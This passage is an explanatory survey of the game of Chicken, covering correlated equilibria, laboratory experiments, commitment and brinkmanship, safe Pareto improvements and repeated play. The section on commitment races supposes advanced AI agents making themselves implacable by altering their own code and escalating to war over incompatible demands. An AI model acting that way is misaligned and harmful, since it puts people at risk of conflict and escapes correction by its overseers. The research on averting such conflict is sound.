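The same construction works in any game of Chicken, with probability b/(b + 2a) on mutual yielding and a/(b + 2a) on each pure equilibrium. Deleting the worst outcome always raises the average payoff, so the players do better than in the mixed equilibrium. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a survey of the field fifty years after Aumann's first paper, gives the same formula for the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff when 2R > T + S. When 2R is smaller than T + S, the total is higher if the mediator never recommends mutual yielding. With T = 12, for example, the construction gives each player an expected payoff of about 7.38, compared with 7.5 from the coin flip.

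### Why the players cannot get 7

A mediator cannot recommend mutual yielding more than three times in seven and still be obeyed. Suppose the mediator recommends it half the time, and each pure equilibrium a quarter of the time. If both players obeyed, each would expect 6.5. But a player told to yield would infer that the other dares only one time in three. Daring is then worth 6 and yielding only 5⅔, so both players would ignore the recommendation to yield.

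A player told to yield will obey only if the other player is likely enough to have been told to dare. In the running example, that probability must be at least 40%. The conditions 3d₁ ≥ 2m and 3d₂ ≥ 2m require each pure equilibrium to be at least two-thirds as likely as mutual yielding, so m can't be more than 3/7. In the other 4/7 of cases, the players average at most 6, so no correlated equilibrium can give both players more than 6 3/7.

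| Arrangement | Both yield | One dares alone | Crash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 36% | 48% | 16% | 5.4 |
| Coin flip | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 43% | 57% | 0% | 6 3/7 |
| Mutual yielding (not an equilibrium) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7 |

A mediator who can only suggest moves privately, and can't punish anyone, can recover nearly two-thirds of the 1.6 points that each player loses in the mixed equilibrium. To recover the rest, the players would need something that makes it unattractive to dare when the other player yields.

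The best device is also the most fragile, because a player told to yield is exactly indifferent between yielding and daring. Even a slight suspicion that the other player might be too timid to dare is then a reason to disobey. Under Aumann's original device, a player told to yield expects 5 from yielding and 4.5 from daring. Each player averages about a tenth of a point less than under the best device, but in practice the margin is probably worth that loss.

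### Correlation can also make things worse

We can also delete mutual yielding from the mixed equilibrium instead of the crash. After we rescale the remaining probabilities, the players crash a quarter of the time and each dares alone three-eighths of the time. This is also a correlated equilibrium, but each player expects only 4.5, the lowest equal payoff any correlated equilibrium gives.

It seems odd that anyone would obey such a mediator. But a player told to yield knows that the other has been told to dare, and so yields gladly. A player told to dare faces a 60% chance that the other will yield, and does no better by yielding. Neither can gain by disobeying alone, although both would be better off if they dismissed the mediator and went back to the mixed equilibrium. (In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, participants were less willing to follow a bad device than a good one.)

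Correlated play doesn't need a mediator. In his 1987 paper, Aumann assumes that players have different information about the world, including about what the others will do, and that it is common knowledge that each chooses the best action given their information. He also assumes a common prior, meaning that the players would agree on all probabilities if they had the same information. He proves that their actions must then follow a correlated equilibrium. As in the belief interpretation of the mixed equilibrium, nobody has to randomise.

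This defence of the concept predicts little about Chicken. In the running example, it implies that rational players crash at most 25% of the time and both yield at most 43% of the time, but it allows a wide range of behaviour within those limits. It also makes the strong assumption that players share a common prior. Duffy and Feltovich cite the economist Faruk Gul's objection that a theory should explain how players come to share one. One answer is that a mediator announces the probabilities. Another is that players learn from experience, since some simple rules based on regret lead to correlated play over many rounds.

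### Games that signals cannot improve

In some games, no signal can make both players better off than they are in the mixed equilibrium. *Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) proves a theorem about this for completely mixed equilibria, in which every action has a positive probability. The games in which correlation can't improve on any such equilibrium are exactly the *strategically zero-sum* games, in which each player has the same incentives as in some zero-sum game, even if the actual payoffs don't add up to zero.

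Matching Pennies is the simplest example of a game in Moulin and Vial's class. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Any signal that helps one player predict the other's choice hurts the other player. In Chicken, the players want to choose different actions, so a signal that tells them who will swerve can help both. The coin flip does this in the running example, so that game falls outside the class.

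Moulin and Vial also considered a more demanding arrangement, in which players decide whether to commit to a device before they hear its recommendation. In some games this allows higher payoffs than any correlated equilibrium, but Forges and Ray note that it adds nothing when each player has only two actions. In Chicken, always daring instead of committing changes a player's result only when the device would have recommended yielding, so the comparison is the same as before and 6 3/7 is still the limit.

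### Whether people follow recommendations

Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested whether a mediator could take people beyond the coin flip. Their game of Chicken had T = 48, R = 39, S = 9 and P = 3. The private recommendations were for both to yield 25% of the time and for each pure equilibrium 37.5% of the time. For this game, that is the mixed equilibrium with the crash deleted. If both players obey, each expects 31.125, against 28.5 from the coin flip and 21 in the mixed equilibrium. (Duffy and Feltovich put the last figure at 20.4, but the payoffs they print imply 21.)

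Participants followed about 80% of the recommendations. They earned well over the mixed-equilibrium payoff, but less than they would have by always obeying. Cason and Sharma stress that players were reluctant to follow certain recommendations, while Duffy and Feltovich find this reading somewhat pessimistic.

Players might disobey a recommendation because they don't trust the other player to follow theirs, or because they care about what the other player earns. To separate these explanations, Cason and Sharma had participants play against robots that always followed their recommendations. Participants then followed their own often enough to produce the correlated equilibrium. But playing against a robot removes both distrust and concern for another person's earnings, so in a further treatment, other participants received the money the robots earned. Participants still produced the correlated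 equilibrium, so Cason and Sharma concluded that distrust, rather than concern for others, explained the disobedience between humans.

The choice of device made distrust especially damaging. A player told to yield in this game expects 21 from either action, even if the other player is certain to obey, so the robots gave such a player no positive reason to yield. A mild dislike of risk may have been enough to make players yield, since yielding leads to 9 or 39 and daring to 3 or 48.

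Keeping the recommendations secret may itself discourage people from following them. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compared the coin flip with Aumann's three-outcome device in a game with T = 17, R = 14, S = 11 and P = 2. Since R is halfway between T and S, both devices give each player an expected payoff of 14 if everyone obeys. Forty-eight participants played with each device, for 20 rounds with changing partners.

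| | Coin flip | Three-outcome device |
|---|---|---|
| Followed "dare" | 69% | 65% |
| Followed "yield" | 88% | 75% |
| Followed overall | 78% | 72% |

The only statistically significant difference between the devices was for "yield", which fits the payoffs. Under the coin flip, a player told to yield knows that the other has been told to dare, and loses 9 points by disobeying if the other obeys. Under the private device, a player told to yield knows that the other has an even chance of having been told to yield too, so the expected loss from disobeying is only 3 points.

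These rates of obedience may be too low for the devices to improve on the mixed equilibrium. If partners disobeyed independently of each other, they would crash in roughly 8% of meetings with the coin flip and 13% with the private device, compared with 6% in this game's mixed equilibrium. Each player would average about 13.0 with the coin flip and 12.5 with the private device, less than the 13.25 of the mixed equilibrium. A device that sometimes tells players to dare can therefore make them worse off when a quarter of those told to yield refuse. But this doesn't show that these devices did harm, because Bone and colleagues ran no sessions without them, and the same people might have crashed more often if left alone.

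### Asking people to design the device

Anufriev and colleagues asked 100 undergraduates to take the mediator's place and design recommendations for pairs of robots, which would obey only if obeying was in their own interest. Each student had 24 balls and coloured the two halves of each ball red or blue. For each pair of robots, the computer would draw a ball, split it, and give each robot one half as its recommendation. Students had five attempts at each of five games. After each attempt they learned whether the robots had followed every recommendation and, if so, whether a better colouring existed.

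A student earned no points for a device if any robot had a reason to disobey it. Otherwise the student earned points equal to the average payoff of the worse-off robot, which rewarded devices that were both efficient and fair.

Three of the games are especially useful to compare. In all of them T = 6 and R = 5.

| | S | P | Best device | It pays | Students who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
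| Chicken, first version | 1 | 0 | Both yield 1/3, each dares alone 1/3 | 4 | 18% |
| Chicken, second version | 2 | 0 | Both yield 1/2, each dares alone 1/4 | 4.5 | 30% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 4 | Both always dare | 4 | 37% |

On the first attempt at each Chicken game, most students made recommendations that the robots would not follow. The most common design told both robots to yield every time. Students then adjusted their designs, and by the fifth attempt, 93% had found a correlated equilibrium in the first version of the game and 96% in the second. The best device was the most common design in both versions, but the coin flip was also popular, and on average students recommended mutual yielding less often than they could have.

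Students adjusted much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Daring is always the better choice there, so no signal about the other robot can make yielding worthwhile. The only device that works is one that always recommends mutual daring. By the fifth attempt, the average design still gave mutual daring only about half the probability, and students kept recommending mutual yielding.

The first version of Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in the payoff for mutual daring, which is 0 instead of 4. This lower payoff allows a mediator to recommend yielding, because a robot told to yield risks a crash if it dares instead.

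Students had much more room for error in Chicken, where about a sixth of all possible probability distributions are correlated equilibria, than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one is. That explains part of the gap between 93% and 37%. But the one working device in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs no randomisation or fine adjustment, and most students still missed it. Anufriev and colleagues suggest that they had trouble separating their own cooperative outlook from the robots' self-interest. In Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, 79% of the same students found the best device, a coin flip that self-interested robots will follow.

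## Commitments and threats: making the other side yield

A mediator can only suggest who should yield. A player who wants the 9 points may try to make the other player yield by giving up their own ability to do so. In the usual story, one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver must choose between 3 points for yielding and 0 for crashing, and so yields. The result is the pure equilibrium that the first driver prefers.

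In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer claims to be unwilling to pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000, any higher price would bring the buyer's total cost above the value of the house. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

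A similar bet works in Chicken. If player 1 would forfeit 4 points by yielding, yielding is worth −1 against a darer and 3 against a yielder, so daring is better for player 1 in both cases. Player 2 can see this and yields, so player 1 gets 9 and forfeits nothing.

### What a commitment requires

Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, writes that a commitment works only if the other player can observe it and the player who makes it cannot reverse it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world after a nuclear attack, but the machine deters nobody yet because the Soviets plan to announce it a few days later.

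A commitment can make the other player yield even if that player isn't certain it is irreversible. In the running example, player 2 does best to yield whenever the chance that player 1 will dare is above 40%. If the crash payoff is −15, this threshold drops to 10%. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment on messages, players carried out 43% of their one-line threats, which was below the 50% threshold for yielding in that game.

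One weakness of Schelling's bet is that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A commitment is safer if the people who could cancel it are hard to reach.

A commitment also has to come before the other side's. Schelling imagines a culture where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever says them first wins, since the other can only take the offer or leave it. But if two people bargain by letter, and each is bound from the moment of signing, both may sign before either letter arrives and be stuck with incompatible demands. Someone known to be unreachable has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment can't deter them from making their own.

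### Brinkmanship

A driver without a steering wheel will certainly crash if the other driver doesn't yield. Few governments would accept that certainty when the crash is a nuclear war, and they would struggle to convince anyone that they had. Schelling's alternative is to create a risk of disaster. You probably won't believe someone in a rowing boat who threatens to drown you both unless you row. But if they start rocking the boat, you have a reason to row because it might capsize, even though neither of you wants to drown.

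Schelling defines *brinkmanship* as the deliberate creation of a recognisable risk of war that nobody completely controls. After one player makes a commitment, the outcome depends on what the opponent does. In brinkmanship, both players may still be able to back down, but the disaster can happen before either does. Schelling therefore compares the brink to a slope on which people may slip despite their best efforts, rather than a cliff edge where they can stand firmly and decide whether to jump.

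How much risk is a player willing to run? Suppose the crash payoff is −15, and player 2 believes that player 1 will give way if player 2 holds out a little longer. With probability r, a crash happens first. Holding out is then worth

9(1 − r) − 15r = 9 − 24r,

while yielding now is worth 3. Player 2 holds out only if r is below 1/4. With a crash payoff of 0, the limit is 2/3. So a worse crash means that a smaller risk is frightening enough. But player 1 is in the same boat and has the same limit, and creating a risk doesn't guarantee that the other side will yield first. Even an opponent who gives way needs time to do it, and for this reason Schelling warns that too large a risk can defeat its purpose.

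### When both players can commit

Now suppose both players can commit to daring, and each must decide whether to commit before seeing the other's decision. They then learn who has committed. If only one has, the other yields. If neither has, they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 5.4.

| | Player 2 commits | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 commits** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
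| **Player 1 waits** | 3, 9 | 5.4, 5.4 |

This is another game of Chicken, with R lowered from 7 to 5.4. It has two pure equilibria, in which one player commits and the other waits, so the players are no closer to settling who should yield. In its mixed equilibrium, a = 9 − 5.4 = 3.6 and b = 3. Each player waits with probability 3/6.6, or 0.455, and commits with probability 0.545. The expected payoff is

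0.455 × 5.4 + 0.545 × 3 ≈ 4.09.

Both players commit, and crash, about 30% of the time. In another 21% of cases neither commits, and 16% of those also end in a crash. The total crash rate is about 33%, twice what it was when nobody could commit. Each player would like to be the only one able to commit, but both do worse when both can.

The players would do somewhat better if the outcome when both wait were more attractive. If they then tossed a coin to decide who dares, that outcome would be worth an average of 6 to each. Each player would commit 50% of the time, they would crash 25% of the time, and each would expect a payoff of 4.5.

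Adding an earlier opportunity to commit makes both players worse off. If both wait at the earlier stage, each now expects only 4.09. Each therefore commits 62% of the time at that stage, and the expected payoff falls to 3.41. As the number of stages grows, the crash rate approaches one half and the expected payoff approaches 3, which a player could have had by always yielding.

### Commitment races

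Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this pressure to commit ever earlier and argues that it could be dangerous for advanced AI agents. "Earlier" here means knowing less about the other agents, rather than earlier in time. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions will give in to any commitment it learns about, so it has a reason to commit before it learns of the others' commitments. It may then commit before it has thought enough to do so wisely.

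Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently because they use rival formulas for dividing a gain fairly. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demands excessive, and they go to war. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might be more prone to such conflicts than people. For instance, an AI might make itself implacable by altering its code, while a person can't become implacable at will. Kokotajlo describes the post's claims as strong but weakly held.

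*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could escape the race, because an agent can avoid being influenced by another's commitment by making its own before simulating the other. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim, saying that the proposal might still stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Ignoring the other agent doesn't prevent clashes by itself, because two agents who both do so until they have committed are in the same position as the players in the table above.

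A more promising reply is to make commitments conditional on each other. Suppose player 1 commits to "yield if the other player has made this same commitment, and dare otherwise". If player 2 does the same, each gets 7. A player who deviated would face a darer and get at most 3, so mutual yielding is now an equilibrium. Each player must be able to check the other's commitment, which may be feasible for programs that can read each other's code.

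However, the same method supports many other outcomes. Player 1 might offer to yield half the time if player 2 always yields, which would give player 1 an expected payoff of 8 and player 2 an expected payoff of 5. Player 2 might insist on the reverse. Two incompatible conditional commitments can lead to a crash, just as unconditional ones can.

It may not help for each player to promise to drop the commitment if the other turns out to have made one too, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AIs. An opponent who knows that you will back down has a reason to make a high demand and stick to it. If you expect this, you have a reason to leave the exception out.

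### Safe Pareto improvements

Players may also fail to reach an agreement because they have different expectations about what would happen without one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the coin flip as an example. If each player expects to dare while the other yields, each expects 9, and neither wants a coin flip worth 6. Players who expect less may pretend to be just as confident to get a better deal.

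In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that avoid this dispute. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would otherwise have played. In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If the commissions can send armies, they are playing Chicken with T = 2, R = 1, S = 0 and P = −3, where the crash is a war.

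The countries agree that neither commission may send an army. A commission can still claim the desert by sending its country's leader. If both do so, there is no war and each country gets 1, but the countries instruct their commissions to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3. The commissions therefore face the same choice as before and should make the same decisions. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, because an army would defeat an unarmed leader.

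In the mixed equilibrium, both commissions claim the desert one time in sixteen, so the agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know how often the commissions would have clashed, because the agreement leaves them no worse off even if the commissions would never have clashed.

The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scales of the payoffs. Both assumptions concern the game as the delegates see it, so the countries must make sure that the delegates treat the harmless clash as a war.

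Suppose the players in the running example can replace the crash, which has a payoff of −15, with an outcome worth 0.

| | Each dares | Crash rate | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original crash, −15 | 10% | 1% | 6.6 |
| Milder crash, behaviour unchanged | 10% | 1% | 6.75 |
| Milder crash, players adjust | 40% | 16% | 5.4 |

If delegates still behave as if the crash were worth −15, each player gains an average of 0.15 points (1% of 15). But if they respond to the real payoffs, they are back in the original example, where the milder crash encourages them to dare. Against an opponent who dares only 10% of the time, daring is now worth 8.1 points and yielding 6.6. Even if the players dare slightly more often, both still gain from the milder crash as long as each dares less than about 14.6% of the time.

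### Whether behaviour would stay the same

Even if delegates ignore the milder crash, the players who choose them may respond to it. A player who knows that crashes now do less harm can send a more aggressive delegate. Even without reasoning this way, players who copy whatever has worked will end up using aggressive delegates if these now earn higher payoffs.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and suggests two conditions that might rule it out. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the agreement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. An agent that demands 60% of a prize from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails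 the second if it would have demanded only 50% from a counterpart it knew would refuse. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition is needed. The second seems closer to the original worry, because an agent that expects most others to join can become more aggressive towards everyone.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents who choose computer programs to play for them. If the programs' original choices would lead to a conflict, they can renegotiate by searching for an outcome that both agents prefer. Under certain conditions, each agent wants to use such a program, and each does at least as well as it would by conceding fully to the other's demands.

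In the running example with P = 0, that would mean getting at least 3 instead of crashing, which raises the mixed-equilibrium payoff from 5.4 to at least 5.88 if behaviour stays the same. If the players adjusted, though, a guarantee of exactly 3 would remove every reason to yield, and if both then always dared, each would get only 3. It is therefore crucial that agents can verify how each other's programs would have acted under different circumstances. DiGiovanni's agenda lists this among the assumptions that researchers still need to examine or relax, along with the assumption that agents don't expect those who refuse to renegotiate to punish them with higher demands.

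A different approach changes all the payoffs in proportion, so that the players' real incentives stay the same. In a *token game*, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also study in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, players choose between meaningless tokens after committing to turn the result into real actions. Their later paper adds payments and applies the method to a game of Chicken with T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = −9. Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2. Player 2 would never choose this, since yielding always gives a higher payoff.

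The players agree to replace each payoff with half its value plus 2.5. A lone darer still gets 5, but a lone yielder gets 3 instead of 1, mutual yielding gives each player 4 instead of 3, and a crash gives each −2 instead of −9. To produce the payoffs of 5 and 3 when player 1 dares alone, player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 points. In the mixed equilibrium, each player still dares one time in six, because the same rescaling applies to the payoffs from daring and yielding. The expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83 without either player having to exaggerate how bad a crash would be.

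This method can't improve the running example. Mutual yielding already has the highest total there, so both players' 7s must stay the same, and any proportional change that raises the 3 would lower the 9. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling an outside party a contract whose value depends on the tokens. They prove that such contracts make safe improvements possible in almost every game whose total payoff is not constant. In randomly generated games, payments between the players also made safe improvements much more common.

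Players may still disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, and they need to convince each other that they have adopted it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies a version for agents built from large language models. The developer gives the agent a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that the agent cares about protecting as much as its real goals, in the hope that others will threaten that instead. A threatener who doubts that the agent cares about the surrogate goal will go back to threatening its real goals.

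DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If an agent settles its demands first and then adopts a surrogate goal so that a failed threat does no real harm, it has set those demands with nothing at stake.

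## Repeated play: retaliation, taking turns and learning

Players who expect to meet again can base later moves on what happened earlier. Suppose that after every round of the running example, the same two players play another round with probability w. The expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is 1/(1 − w), so w = 1/2 means two rounds on average and w = 0.9 means ten.

Mutual yielding can last if a player who would gain 2 points by daring now expects to lose at least as much later.

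### How likely another round must be

Suppose both players start by yielding, and agree that if one of them ever dares alone, that player will yield in every later round while the other dares. A player who keeps to mutual yielding expects 7/(1 − w) points in total. A player who dares gets 9 now and 3 in each later round. Keeping to mutual yielding is at least as good when

7/(1 − w) ≥ 9 + 3w/(1 − w).

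Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 7 ≥ 9 − 6w, so w must be at least 1/3. At w = 1/3, the game lasts an average of only one and a half rounds.

The punishment is self-enforcing because each round of it is a pure equilibrium, so the offender can't gain by daring. The same punishment would fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the offender would do better by defecting too. In the earlier version with 4 points for mutual daring, the harshest self-enforcing punishment is mutual daring, and w must be at least 2/5.

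One drawback is that the injured player ends up with 9 a round instead of 7, and so has no reason to forgive. If either player dares by mistake, the pair may be stuck permanently with an unequal outcome.

A more even-handed response is for both players to play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each of them 5.4 a round. Putting 5.4 in place of 3 gives 7 ≥ 9 − 3.6w, so w must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. But each player would then gain 1.6 points a round if they agreed to forget the offence. If the offender expects them to do that, the threat won't be a deterrent.

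A worse crash also weakens this threat, because it raises the mixed equilibrium payoff. With P = −15 that payoff is 6.6, and w must be at least 5/6.

*Tit for tat* is a simpler strategy, in which a player yields in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Someone who dares once against such a partner gains 2 points in that round but loses 4 in the next, when the partner dares and the offender yields. Daring once therefore brings no net gain if 4w ≥ 2, or w ≥ 1/2. Daring forever is easier to deter, since it brings 9 points once and nothing afterwards.

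However, the injured player may not want to retaliate. If both players follow tit for tat after one of them has dared, they take turns daring, and the injured player gets 9, 3, 9, 3 and so on. Not retaliating would give that player 7 every round, which is worth more whenever w is above 1/2.

Knowing which round is last undermines cooperation less in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players dare in the last round whatever has happened before, so nothing deters them from daring in the round before it, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. In Chicken, players can save a reward for the end. Suppose they know they will play 50 rounds and plan to yield together for 48, then each dare alone once. Anyone who dares early must yield in all the remaining rounds. Even in round 48, a player who dares gains 2 points but then loses 6,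 getting 3 + 3 in the last two rounds instead of 9 + 3.

### Whether cooperators can spread

These calculations assume that both players already follow the same plan. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how cooperation could spread through a population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Cooperation among egoists in Prisoners' Dilemma and Chicken games* (Lipman 1986) extended this approach to Chicken.

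A population of players who always dare cannot last in Chicken, because a newcomer who always yields does better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a newcomer who always cooperates does worse than the defectors, so constant defection is much harder to displace.

A population that plays the mixed equilibrium in every round is sturdier. Any lone newcomer gets 5.4 a round against it, whatever they do, so none has an advantage. But a small cluster of cooperators can invade. Suppose that they play tit for tat, and that a share k of their meetings is with each other. They get 7 a round in those meetings and 5.4 in the rest, which averages

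5.4 + 1.6k.

The rest of the population gets almost exactly 5.4 as long as the cluster is small, so any k above zero is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with 4 points for mutual daring, tit-for-tat players lose a point at the start of every meeting with someone who always dares. With w = 0.9, at least 3% of their meetings must be with each other to make up for this.

Players who always yield would spread just as well at first. Retaliation becomes important once cooperators are common, because players who always dare would get 9 a round against those who always yield.

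The argument for mutual yielding depends on 2R being greater than T + S. In Lipman's view, strong forces push players towards the socially best outcome in Chicken, and the main obstacle to cooperation is that this outcome isn't always mutual yielding.

### Taking turns

If T is 12 in the running example, two players who take turns daring average 7.5 points a round, compared with 7 for mutual yielding. Tit for tat can't sustain mutual yielding in this game at any w, because a player gains 5 points by daring once and loses only 4 when the other player retaliates. In general, tit for tat can sustain mutual yielding only if 2R > T + S, which means that mutual yielding gives a higher average than taking turns.

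Taking turns needs no threat, because the players play a pure equilibrium in every round. It is therefore stable however unlikely another round is. This is also true in the original running example, although the payoff there is only 6 a round.

The players still have to settle who dares first. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, study a way to do this without communication. Both players randomise until exactly one of them dares. From then on, each copies the other's last move, which makes them alternate. Lau and Mui prove that every game of Chicken with T + S > 2R has exactly one equilibrium of this kind for any value of w.

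With T = 12 and w = 0.9, their formula gives each player a 41% chance of daring in each round until one dares and the other yields, compared with 62.5% in the mixed equilibrium of a single round. Players dare less often because future turns make losing the first one less serious. Reaching a one-sided outcome takes 2.1 rounds on average, counting the round in which it happens. Each player expects 72.3 points in total, compared with 70 if both always yield.

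Lau and Mui show that a bigger gap between the good turn and the bad one doesn't always prolong the struggle over who goes first in Chicken. In one of their examples, each player gets 90 if both yield and 10 if they crash, the two payoffs in a one-sided outcome add up to 200, and w is 0.6. If the darer gets twice as much as the yielder, each player dares only 35% of the time at first, and settling the order takes 2.2 rounds on average. If the darer gets four times as much, each dares 48% of the time, and it takes 2.0 rounds. The order stays unsettled when both players yield as well as when both dare, so a stronger temptation to dare can shorten the struggle. The effect is small, and it reverses once players dare more than half the time.

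People do take turns. Lau and Mui mention fishermen in Turkey who rotate the best fishing spots, and three laboratory studies in which players failed to coordinate at first and then often alternated round by round. One of these studies is Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir's experiment on Chicken between groups. Lau and Mui classify its game as a borderline case in which, once one side has yielded, the other side's yielding adds nothing, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

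*The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone on a game called Battle of the Exes, in which two players want the same prize and get nothing if they go to the same place. Turn-taking was much more common when players could watch each other approach than when they chose simultaneously, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly. Neither this game nor Bornstein's rewards players for yielding together, so these experiments don't show whether people would take turns when mutual yielding earns more.

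How players cooperate may also depend on how much their payoffs vary from round to round. In the two-player experiments in *Which way to cooperate*, entering a market hurt the other player, and each player had a private value for entering. Cooperative pairs took turns entering when the possible values were similar. When the values were widely spread, they entered only if their own value was high, so the player who valued entry more got it more often.

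Engle-Warnick (2007), in *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, used a game of Chicken in which taking turns paid clearly more than mutual yielding. The payoffs were T = 180, R = 90, S = 60 and P = 30 Canadian cents, so alternating would have paid each player an average of 120 cents a round. The chance of another round was 0.8, just above the 0.75 needed to sustain mutual yielding by making any player who deviates yield in every later round. The 44 participants played 20 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner.

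Participants were more likely to dare if their partner had just dared, and daring became more common over the session. Engle-Warnick reads the first result as evidence of tit for tat, but turn-taking could produce the same pattern, because players who take turns also copy their partner's last move. Someone taking turns should also be less likely to dare after daring themselves, but participants' own last move had a clear effect in only two of the four sessions, and in opposite directions. Successful turn-taking can't have been the norm, though, because participants averaged no more than about 92 cents a round in any of the five games.

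### Learning from regret

Retaliation and turn-taking both require players to think about how a partner will respond. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, studied players who only look back at their own results. In their procedure, *regret matching*, a player looks at every round in which they chose the same action as in the last round, and works out how much more they would have earned by choosing the other action in those rounds if their partner's actions had stayed the same. If they would have earned more, they switch with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise they repeat their last action.

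Suppose player 1 has dared in four of ten rounds, crashing three times and daring alone once. The player earned 9 points in those four rounds and would have earned 3 + 3 + 3 + 7 = 16 by yielding, so the regret is 7 points, or 0.7 per round played. The player divides this by a fixed number to get the probability of switching to yielding. The number must be large enough that there is always some chance of not switching. If it is 7, the probability of switching is 10%.

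Regret has a close connection with correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by disobeying private recommendations. If c is the share of rounds that end in a crash and d₁ the share in which only player 1 dares, player 1's average regret for daring is

3c − 2d₁.

It is zero or negative when 2d₁ ≥ 3c, which is exactly the condition for player 1 to obey a recommendation to dare. The regret for yielding gives the other condition in the same way. So when no regret is positive, the record of past play is a correlated equilibrium.

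Hart and Mas-Colell prove that in any game with finitely many players and actions, if every player uses regret matching, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The players need no mediator to send them signals, because their shared history serves as the signal. Each player needs to know their own payoffs and what everyone has done, but not the other players' payoffs.

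The theorem doesn't establish which correlated equilibrium the players will approach, or even that they will settle near one. Hart and Mas-Colell note that average play either converges to a pure equilibrium or keeps leaving the set of correlated equilibria, by smaller and smaller margins. If it stayed inside the set, all regrets would be zero, so the players would repeat the same outcome for ever and the average would move towards it.

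In the running example, the set includes arrangements that give each player anything from 4.5 to 6 3/7, as well as the unequal pure equilibria. It excludes permanent mutual yielding. Two players who always yield each accumulate 2 points of regret per round, so regret matching will eventually make one of them dare. The regret calculation leaves out the retaliation that makes mutual yielding worthwhile in repeated play.

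Researchers still use variants of regret matching, which were central to the first programs to play poker at a superhuman level. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, proved that one variant, which resets negative regrets to zero after each round, quickly approaches a Nash equilibrium in *potential games*. These are games in which a single function records what any player gains by switching. (Ordinary regret matching can be extremely slow, but their proof of this uses games with many actions.)

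Chicken is a potential game. In the running example, its potential function can be 0 when both players yield, 2 when one dares alone and −1 when they crash. The function is highest at the two pure equilibria, so players whose strategy changes increase it move away from mutual yielding.

### Friedman and colleagues' experiment

*On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people who respond to regret reach a correlated equilibrium without any signals. Its game of Chicken had T = 600, R = 500, S = 200 and P = 100. Each player expects 350 in the mixed equilibrium and 433 in the best correlated equilibrium, which puts equal weight on every outcome except the crash. If both players yield, each gets 500.

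The 136 participants played eight blocks of 50 rounds, with the same partner throughout a block. Bars on the screen compared each participant's two actions, but what they showed varied by session. *Counterfactual* bars showed what the other action would have earned in the rounds where the participant had used the current one. *Average* bars showed what each action had earned when the participant used it.

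Participants with low information saw little besides these bars and their own past actions and payoffs. They didn't know the payoff table or their partner's actions. Participants with high information saw all of this. The table gives the results for the last 30 rounds of each block, with average payoffs calculated from the reported frequencies.

| | Both yield | One dares alone | Crash | Average payoff |
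|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low information, counterfactual bars | 7% | 85% | 7% | about 385 |
| Low information, average bars | 39% | 49% | 12% | about 405 |
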